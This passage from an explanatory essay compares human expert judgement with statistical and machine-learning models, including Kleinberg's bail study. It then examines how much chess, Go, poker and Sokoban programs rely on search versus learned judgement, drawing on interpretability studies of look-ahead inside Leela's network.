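Experts are still needed despite these results. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant information but bad at combining it. He cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors recorded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated the overall severity of each. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression formula that combined the features did predict survival. The doctors had already recorded the information the formula needed for a good prediction, so it didn't rely on any concept they lacked.

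### Judges and bail

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues extended this kind of comparison to machine learning. They studied the hearings at which American judges decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. New York asks its judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court.

The working-paper version of *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* describes a model built on 443,751 New York cases and tested on another 110,938. The model used gradient-boosted trees, which combine a long series of small decision trees. Its inputs came from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Judges had this information, and they also saw the defendant in person and received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist.

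Comparing the model with judges is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. If the model would have released someone the judge jailed, the researchers can't predict what that person would have done just from released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have noticed something the records leave out.

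Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing strict and lenient judges. Within the same courthouse and period, defendants come before judges more or less at random. If two judges each see 100 similar defendants, the lenient one might release 90 and the strict one 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 10 that the model rates as riskiest, as if they had been jailed. This leaves 80 released defendants in each group, and court records show whether each of them appeared in court. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 failed to appear but only 8 of the model's 80 did, the model made better choices than the strict judge about whom else to jail.

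In one analysis, the working paper estimates that the algorithm could reduce crime by 18.8% without lowering the release rate, or jail 24.5% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures are projections, since no court had let the model make its decisions.

Logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability, also improved on the judges' decisions. Its gain was 80% as large as machine learning's. The rest presumably came from combinations of age, charges and record that the formula couldn't express. Those inputs are all familiar to judges, even if some of the combinations are not.

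Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had modelled his psychologists. The results suggest that judges treat noise as useful information. If judges learned something valuable from a defendant's manner in court, they should do better than a model that uses only the file.

Some of this apparent noise may be a consistent reaction to something the model doesn't see. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) found that an algorithm given only a defendant's mug shot could account for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' jailing decisions. A judge who always reacted to faces in the same way would be consistent, but the reaction would look like inconsistency to anyone using a model without the photographs. If the judge was making a mistake, it would be giving weight to the wrong input.

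Judges, like grandmasters, may have aims that the scored outcome doesn't measure. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail decisions partly because they depend on a fairly narrow prediction, whereas sentencing also has to reflect things like deterrence and remorse. They argue that earlier researchers who compared clinicians with formulas largely ignored the problem of missing outcomes and paid too little attention to other aims, which makes it hard to judge how robust their results are.

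Not every algorithm beats people. According to *Psychological AI*, the commercial risk score COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables but predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### Noise, bias and missing information

The lens model equation is built from correlations, so it doesn't measure errors that are the same in every case. If a forecaster sets every probability 10 percentage points too high, the correlation with the outcomes doesn't change. A fuller account of forecasting error therefore separates bias, noise and lack of information.

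Let p be the best probability that anyone could give using the forecaster's information. Suppose the actual forecast is p plus a constant bias b and random noise with an average of zero and a variance of s². Then

expected squared error = error of p + b² + s²

where the error of p is the squared error that would remain without bias or noise. With a bias of 0.1 and noise that typically moves the forecast by 0.2 (its standard deviation), the two add 0.01 and 0.04. Removing the noise would help four times as much as removing the bias.

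Applying a rule consistently removes noise, and fitting the rule to past outcomes can also remove bias. Reducing the error of p requires more information, which may include patterns in the evidence that the forecaster missed. If a machine has an unfamiliar but useful representation, its advantage should appear as a reduction in this error.

In most of the tasks above, people had already chosen and measured a short list of inputs. Karelaia and Hogarth found that replacing judges with their models helped less when the judges had to work out the inputs themselves. In tasks with more than three inputs, judges who did so had a mean accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for judges who were given the inputs. These judges may have been using information that the researchers' models left out. Some models also find inputs that experts overlook, for example in medical images.

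Chess has no such list of ready-made inputs. A weighted sum of the pieces on each square can't represent whether a pawn blocks a bishop's diagonal, because that depends on several squares at once. Applying such a sum with perfect consistency would not produce a strong player, so AlphaZero's advantage must come largely from a better rule or from its search.

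## What is lost when search is removed

Researchers can switch off AlphaZero's search to measure how much of its strength is stored in the network and how much depends on computation while it chooses a move.

### How the search uses the network

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself. The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. For every move in the tree it stores the same three numbers as the original AlphaGo: the policy's probability (P), the number of tries (N) and the average evaluation (Q). It then repeats these steps, and each repetition counts as one *simulation*:

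1. From the current position, follow the move with the highest Q + U, where U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). Do the same at each later position, for both sides, until the line reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Run the network once on the new position. The value output is its evaluation, and the policy output supplies P for the moves available there.
3. Go back along the line, add 1 to the N of every move in it, and include the new evaluation in each Q.

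In a match, the program plays the move with the highest N when the simulations run out.

Suppose a player can choose between moves A, B and C, to which the policy network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), untried moves have a Q of 0, and the bonus is exactly P / (1 + N). With invented evaluations, the search might begin like this:

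| Simulation | Line followed | New evaluation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Q + U for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | A | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | A and a reply | −0.7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | B | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 4 | B and a reply | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The policy network alone would have played A. A player who ran the value network once after each move would also have preferred A to B, because A's first evaluation was higher. The search switched to B only after finding a strong reply to A.

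### Go and chess programs without search

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament of Go programs both with and without its search. The complete program, given five seconds a move, reached an Elo rating of 5185, while the raw network, which always played the policy's most probable move, reached 3055. According to the Elo formula, the raw network would score about one point in 210,000 games against the complete program. That figure is impractical to check, but the gap is clearly very large.

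The raw network, which chose each move with a single forward pass, was rated just below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui (rated 3144), and far below the version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world (rated 3739). Both of those versions used search. The ratings come from games between programs, so they are only indirect evidence of how the raw network would have done against people.

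Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a similar test in chess with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Each program played in three versions, one with a search of 400 simulations, one with the value network alone and one with the policy network alone. The value version ran its network on the position after each legal move and picked the move that led to the best-rated position. The policy version played the move its network rated most probable. Every pair of players in the tournament played 400 games.

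The table gives their results. The expected scores come from the Elo formula and are for games against the same program with its search.

| Program | Version | Elo | Expected score against the full version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | | 95.6% |
| AlphaZero | Value network alone | 1992 | 0.06 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Policy network alone | 1777 | 0.02 | 56.1% |
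| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | | 99.6% |
| Leela | Value network alone | 2418 | 0.07 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Policy network alone | 2292 | 0.04 | 88.6% |

Removing the search made both programs far weaker, but Leela's value network alone was nearly as strong as the older AlphaZero with its search. It was 52 points weaker, which gives it an expected score of 0.43 against AlphaZero, and it solved about the same share of puzzles. Replacing AlphaZero's value network with Leela's added 426 points, almost as much as the 478 points gained by adding a search of 400 simulations to AlphaZero's network. It is unclear how much of the gain from Leela's network came from extra training compute, because Leela's developers had not fully reported how they trained it.

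The test probably understates how much search adds in a serious game, because AlphaZero ran only 400 simulations, which took about 0.3 seconds. In its 2017 match against Stockfish, it examined about 80,000 positions per second.

### What the removal test leaves uncertain

The value version still looks one move ahead. A typical position has roughly 30 legal moves, so it runs its network about 30 times to choose one. Only the policy version chooses a move in a single forward pass, and it was the weakest version of each program.

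The networks also learned to work with a search, so they may be at a disadvantage without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski explain in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) that Leela's policy learns to reproduce how often a search visited each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player who cannot search. Its training games were also played with search, so a network playing alone soon reaches different kinds of positions from those it learned on.

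Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct this in a newer Leela network by training it further on games it played against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, it played as well as before or slightly better. If training for search had been hiding a lot of strength, we would expect a bigger gain, although 2,000 steps is a short run.

The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) takes its AlphaZero ratings from Ruoss and colleagues, but gives 1620 for the policy version and 1853 for the value version, presumably from an earlier draft. Both are about 150 points lower than in the table. The gap between the two versions is nearly the same in both sources, though, so comparisons within a program are more reliable than the absolute ratings.

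### Training a network to imitate Stockfish

AlphaZero's network learned alongside its own search. Ruoss and colleagues also tried distillation, but they used Stockfish's evaluations to train a network that does no search. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the player's chance of winning, and would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. They released the data as a benchmark called ChessBench.

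The student was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It predicted Stockfish's evaluation of a move in a given position. During a game, it scored every legal move this way and played the one with the highest score. The table shows how the results changed with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
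| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest student finished 412 points below its teacher, which gives it an expected score of about 0.09 against the teacher. Making the network 15 times larger added 234 points, but then doubling its size added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would close the gap or whether a different design is needed.

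Memorised positions can't explain the student's success. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data, and nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. But the student still depended on familiar kinds of positions. The 9-million-parameter network was rated 2054 against other programs on Lichess, but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, which uses the normal rules but shuffles the back-row pieces at the start.

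In a smaller experiment with equal amounts of data, networks that learned Stockfish's evaluations had ratings about 250 points higher than one that learned only the move Stockfish chose. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this is because the best move alone doesn't show how good the alternatives were.

### Ratings against people and against programs

The 270-million-parameter network had a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 when it played only against people, but 2299 when it played mostly against other programs. (Blitz games on Lichess give each player 3 to 8 minutes.) The higher rating is at grandmaster level. But the difference of almost 600 points makes it hard to say how AlphaZero's rating of 1992 or Leela's 2292 would compare with human ratings. Adding 600 points to each would assume that every program's rating rises by the same amount when it plays against people.

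Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People rarely play programs on Lichess, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. People resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to spoil a win. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably than people do. Strong players who reviewed its games found that it usually lost to other programs because of a single blunder. If a search would have caught these mistakes, the network's rating against people depends partly on its opponents not calculating well enough to exploit them.

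Because the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them, Ruoss and colleagues also gave it some help from Stockfish. When the network's five best moves all appeared at least 99% certain to win, Stockfish checked this and chose among them. This should matter only in games that are already won.

More recent work has not settled how these networks compare with human experts. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network, playing from a single forward pass, won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, which is well below grandmaster strength. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the evidence from games against people comes almost entirely from online blitz, and online ratings are much higher than in-person ratings. Nobody has tested these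 networks at slow time controls, where human experts have time to calculate.

### Newer networks without search

Better design has reduced the computation that a strong searchless player needs. Monroe and Chalmers built a transformer that learns how each pair of squares is related, because two squares at opposite ends of a bishop's diagonal can be more closely related than two adjacent squares. Using its policy alone, their largest network was rated 2347, slightly higher than the 270-million-parameter network, with about one-thirtieth of the computation per move. In tests on a smaller network, this encoding improved move prediction more than a doubling of the network's size would have. A better representation therefore replaced computation here, but people had chosen it because of how chess pieces move.

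*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) says that even looking one move ahead with a value network beats choosing moves by policy alone. The advantage has shrunk, from 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela in tests by Ruoss and colleagues to 38 for Monroe and Chalmers' network.

Monroe and Chalmers also describe a position that their network evaluated better than a long search did. In a game against Stockfish, Leela had reached a *fortress*, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break into. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as an easy win for itself. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave a draw a probability of 76% and put 93% of its policy on the only move that held the position. This is one example chosen by the network's own designers, but it shows that a learned judgement can succeed where extensive calculation fails. The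 idea behind the judgement was familiar to chess players, who know what a fortress is.

Puzzle scores may be a misleading measure of such progress. Ruoss and colleagues found that puzzle scores rose with playing strength. But when Miłosz and colleagues trained a network only on puzzles, its tactical scores improved more than in any of their other experiments, while its rating fell by roughly 260 points. Their main method, which used self-play, raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network failed, it had ranked the correct move second. The extra training recovered only solutions to which the original network had given a probability of at least about 5%.

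The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, based on games between engines. Those engines played different opponents under different conditions from the searchless networks, so subtracting the ratings doesn't reliably measure the engines' lead.

### How past search becomes stored judgement

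AlphaGo Zero, like AlphaZero, trained its network to match the move probabilities produced by its own search, which usually favoured much better moves than the network's first choice. The improved network then guided the next search, which could find moves that the previous one had missed. In the first training run described by Silver and colleagues, the program played 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move. Assuming 200 moves per game, that is about 1.6 trillion simulations, all used to train a network that can propose a move in one forward pass.

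A system can therefore need search to learn a skill even if it performs almost as well when search is removed after training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick et al., 2020) studied MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of how moves change a game. In most of the environments tested, search helped mainly during training, by giving the policy network better targets to copy and more informative experience to learn from. Shallow search often worked as well as deep search. Search after training improved performance in unfamiliar situations only slightly, and only if the learned model was very accurate.

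Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments don't demand much reasoning, which may explain why removing search reduces performance less in them than in chess and Go. In chess, a tactical detail three moves later can reverse the evaluation of a position, and search has less to correct in tasks without such reversals.

Stored judgement is also more accurate in some positions than in others. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that AlphaZero-style networks playing Connect Four evaluated the most frequent positions most accurately. These positions tend to come early in the game, and a conventional search takes longest to solve them because so many continuations follow. Search solved rare positions more easily, but the networks evaluated them less accurately. This may partly explain why a network and a search work so well together, since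 each is most useful where the other is weak.

Larger networks usually learn more from this process, but not always. In checkers and the African board game Oware, Neumann and Gros found that networks became weaker once they grew past a certain size. In these games, many different sequences of moves lead to the same few endings, so unimportant late positions turn up very often in training. The larger networks evaluated these late positions better but the important early ones worse.

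### How much training replaces a search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off in Hex, a game in which players take turns placing tokens and win by connecting their own two sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method and saved copies at different stages of training. He then had some of these copies play on a 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

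Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much answer-time compute without changing playing strength. He normally used a search of 64 positions. At that rate, a network that evaluated only one position would need about 34 times as much training compute to play equally well, since 15^1.54 ≈ 64 and 10^1.54 ≈ 34.

Jones was surprised that training compute and answer-time compute could replace each other so easily, because he had thought of answer-time compute as much smaller. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet. A small amount of search can therefore do the work of a large amount of training. But a program is trained once and searches at every move, so extra training can reduce the total compute for a program that will play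 many games.

The rate at which extra training can replace search may be different in other games. On a 9×9 board, Jones's best networks already played about as well as a program that plays perfectly, whereas nobody knows what perfect chess looks like.

Jones also found that strength rose smoothly with training compute, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase, until it came close to perfect play. He saw no sudden jump, which he says might have meant that the network had gained some key insight. A network with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. The same thing happens in a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute, and the highest number wins. A player who draws two numbers against an opponent's one wins two times out of three, because each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest.

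Jones suggests that Hex might work similarly, with each player choosing from a pool of strategies that grows with compute, though he accepts that the match could be a coincidence. This idea fits the computation account well, but a smooth curve doesn't rule out new concepts, because a network that learned hundreds of small ones would also improve gradually.

The value of additional compute varies from game to game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style players on Connect Four and Pentago, a game about getting five in a row on a board with rotating sections. They found that a player's expected score depends on the ratio of the training compute the two players received:

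expected score = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

Here C₁ is the player's training compute, C₂ is the opponent's, and α measures how strongly compute affects the score. The value of α was 0.55 in both games, so a player with ten times as much compute as its opponent should score 0.78. Neumann and Gros calculate that Jones's Hex results correspond to an α of about 1.3, which would give 0.95. They don't know why Hex is so different, but suggest that the game itself or the design of the networks could be the cause.

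### Search in poker

Poker programs can search during play, but not from the current position in the usual way, because the opponent's cards are hidden. A bet's value depends on which cards the opponent might hold, and the opponent's earlier play is evidence about that. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) says that a key part of Libratus, the first superhuman program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, was working out, during play, a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand.

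A badly designed search can be worse than none. Researchers measure a poker strategy by its *exploitability*, which is how much worse it does than a perfectly balanced strategy when each faces its toughest opponent. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) tested how well a program responded to a bet size that its prepared strategy didn't cover. The program looked ahead to the end of the betting round and then used stored estimates for the rest of the hand. When those estimates assumed that the opponent would continue in one fixed way, the search was more exploitable than the best known method that did no calculation during play. Pluribus, a later program for games with several players, avoided this problem by letting each player choose among several ways of continuing beyond the point where the search stopped.

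*DeepStack* (2017), which describes another poker program, gives a formula that separates errors of judgement from errors due to too little calculation:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

The first term depends on ε, a limit on the error of the learned value function used where the search stops. The second depends on T, the number of rounds of calculation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the second term but does not change the first. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the actual exploitability could be much lower, but it guarantees strong play only if the value function is accurate and the search runs for enough rounds.

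*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) tested the removal of search in two small card games: Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, and Goofspiel, a bidding game. Here too, the policy network played worse without search, even late in training.

### Do engines with less search play like people?

If a chess engine were like a person who calculates further, limiting its calculation should make its moves more human. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, using Lichess games by players in nine rating bands from 1100 to 1999. They counted how often an engine chose the same move as the person in about 500,000 positions per band.

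Versions of Stockfish limited to searching between 1 and 15 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, chose the same move as the human player between 33% and 41% of the time. The deepest search matched people best at almost every skill level, including players far weaker than the engine. Cutting the depth from 15 to 5 weakened Stockfish but also made it match human moves less often.

Stockfish then evaluated positions using rules written by human experts, so its frequent disagreements with people didn't require any concept that chess players lacked.

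McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested versions of Leela from different stages of its training, and the best matched 46% of human moves. They then trained their own networks, called Maia, on human games instead of self-play, with a separate network for each rating band. The Maia networks chose moves without any search and matched up to 53% of human moves. Adding a small tree search reduced the match by 5 to 10 percentage points. This result applies only to that kind of search and doesn't show that people never look ahead.

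These players were amateurs, and many were playing fast games, so the results may not apply to grandmasters. In an extended test that included stronger players, the best engines came closer to matching human moves as often as Maia did. This may be because strong players and strong engines find the same good moves more often.

Maia's network was based on AlphaZero's, so the contrast with Leela depends heavily on what each learned from. Each Maia network trained on 12 million human games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that the same number of self-play games is enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. Silver and colleagues found a similar contrast in Go, where a network trained on human games was better at predicting expert moves, but a self-taught version overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. Unlike the human games, the self-play games recorded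 moves that a search had already improved.

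## Look-ahead inside a single forward pass

Leela's policy network can choose a strong move in one forward pass. It might do this by recognising patterns, as a player sees at a glance that a knight can attack two pieces at once. Or it might calculate ahead within its own layers, working out that a pawn must capture a sacrificed knight and that a rook can then give checkmate. We can't tell which from playing strength alone, because both methods produce good moves. Researchers have therefore looked for future moves in the network's activations.

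### Three tests on Leela's network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version of Leela with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, reached ratings over 2600 in fast games on Lichess. They describe this as clearly below the best human players but far better than most amateurs.

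The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It calculates a move's probability from the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would also store information about *future* moves on the squares those moves involve.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each side's moves separately. If the network plays the knight move because of the checkmate, information stored on h4 should affect its choice.

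They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They picked alterations that hardly affected the output of a much weaker network, so that the change would matter mainly to a network that looked ahead. They then patched activations from the altered board into a run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

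Replacing the activations on the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the move's probability, so this drop would take a move from 50% to 13%. As expected, the effects were also large for the altered square, which is the source of every difference between the two runs, and for the first move's landing square, which the network uses to calculate its answer. Among the remaining 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

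The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's square in the middle layers and the first move's square in the late layers. Information about the third move therefore seems to travel back to the first move, which the network has to choose now.

Jenner and colleagues found part of the route in an attention head, a component of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, which here are squares of the board. For every pair of squares, an attention head calculates a number that controls how much information passes from one to the other. In head 12 of layer 12, or L12H12, the number for information passing from the third move's landing square to the first move's was often large. Setting only this number to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the whole network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop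 of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that are one move apart for a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook made the third move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where it landed. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with lines longer than three moves, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently uses these heads to work out what a piece would attack from a square it hasn't reached yet.

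A probe given Leela's activations and the first move's landing square correctly predicted the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe's accuracy shows that the network encodes the move two turns ahead, and the other tests show that its choice of move depends on this information.

### How the puzzle selection limits the claim

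Jenner and colleagues filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles down to about 22,500. They dropped every puzzle in which a small network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. In the puzzles they kept, Leela gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at least 50%, and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

These selection rules were reasonable. If Leela fails to solve a puzzle, there's no reason to expect the winning line in its activations. If the opponent has several good replies, the third move depends on which one they choose, so no probe could predict it reliably. But the rules keep only 2.5% of a set of puzzles that were already unusual positions, so we can't infer from the 92% how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

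The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a piece offered there. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17% of the chosen puzzles, where zeroing the single number in L12H12 did less damage than zeroing all the others.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

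Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked in the same network for the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move they did only slightly better than on a random network. Patching the seventh move's square also had a small effect, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

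L12H12 also carries information back from these later moves. It responds most strongly when a player moves to a square, the opponent moves to the same square, and the player then moves somewhere else. This holds whether the sequence covers moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. Cruz takes this as evidence of a general mechanism, since there would be no reason to expect separate rules for each depth to behave so similarly.

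The mechanism is only partly general, though. When the first three moves land on three different squares, patching any single head has little effect. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, matters more in other lines. Leela's network seems to have learned several specialised routines for different kinds of combination, whereas a conventional search program would examine all these lines in the same way.

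To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and both moves led to a clear continuation. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met these and several other conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the probability of a move depends on what follows it, but the effects were fairly small and some groups contained only a few dozen puzzles.

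The opponent's moves are harder to explain. Cruz's probes could predict them, but patching their landing squares had little direct effect unless one of the player's own moves landed there too. A human player's calculation depends heavily on the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in their puzzles to matter, or that hiding it doesn't make the first move look worse, since a sacrifice looks even better to someone who has missed the best defence.

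Cruz says the evidence can't establish whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. After training on many similar checkmates, a network might mark the square where the checkmating move usually lands without computing the moves that lead to it. The experiment with the rook, bishop and knight heads is some evidence against this, because it suggests that the network computes what the piece would do after it arrives. But the experiment doesn't show the full procedure, which nobody has yet described.

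### Solutions found and then overridden

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied how the network's choice develops from layer to layer. They removed the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and turned the remaining activations into move probabilities in the usual way. This gave them 16 players, one for the input and one for each layer, which they entered in a tournament and ran as bots on Lichess.

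The table gives some of the results. Layers are numbered from 0, and the tournament players always chose their most probable move.

| Moves read out after | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| The input | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 860 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| Layer 14 (complete network) | 2268 | 2099 |

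The complete network's blitz rating is about 500 points below the rating Jenner and colleagues report for a similar bot. This may be partly because Sandmann and colleagues added randomness to the first five moves to vary the openings.

The last four layers account for 1,186 of the 1,917 Elo points gained between the input and the final output. The steep rise begins around layer 12, which contains L12H12, so look-ahead may cause some of it. But the biggest gain comes from layer 14, after the information about the third move has reached the first move's square. The early ratings may also be too low, since a layer can contain useful information in a form that the final read-out can't use.

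In one puzzle, the most probable move was a queen move at the input, a capture in the early layers and a check by layer 9. The correct knight sacrifice became the most probable move only at the end. A chess player would recognise that the earlier choices follow simple rules of thumb.

In other puzzles, an intermediate layer finds the right move but the network's final output is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues searched for such puzzles with the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They found 8,648, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Of the 8,648 overridden solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice and 45.6% led to checkmate. In 68.3% of these puzzles, the network's final choice was a quiet move.

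The three tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 97.0% of cases, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. So look-ahead seems to have worked, but something in the late layers outweighed it.

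Sandmann and colleagues suspected a preference for safe play. They measured it with handwritten formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety and threats. The late layers gave more weight than earlier layers to moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then added a fixed set of numbers to the network's activations, chosen to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. Doing this at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the overridden solutions.

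This is good evidence that the preference matters, but steering may do more than reveal answers the network had already calculated. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Some of the gain may come from making the network more aggressive, which tends to help in puzzles because the solution is often a sacrifice or a check.

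The same preference is probably useful in ordinary games, where giving away a piece usually loses. Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training objective was the cause. They ran the search that supplies the network's training targets on the overridden puzzles, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution, but they probably never came up in training.

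Every chess player knows to be cautious about their king, so the override isn't by itself evidence that the network uses an unfamiliar concept. But the Stockfish formulas are only proxies for what the network encodes, and some of the network's features may not match them.

### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers have described learned planning in more detail in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push against a wall can make a level impossible to solve.

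In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a built-in search or model of how moves change the board. The network runs its three layers three times before every move and carries its activations over to the next move. Bush and colleagues define planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and using them to guide behaviour.

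Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the player would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, these formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which resembles a standard method called bidirectional search. They also changed over time, for example when an obvious route turned out to be blocked.

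To test whether the network follows these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's activations to favour the long route. Edits to the third layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

The network's plans improve when it has more time to compute. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it receives a small penalty for every step. The six extra rounds removed about 75% of the early circles, so the network seems to have learned to walk in circles to gain time for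 planning.

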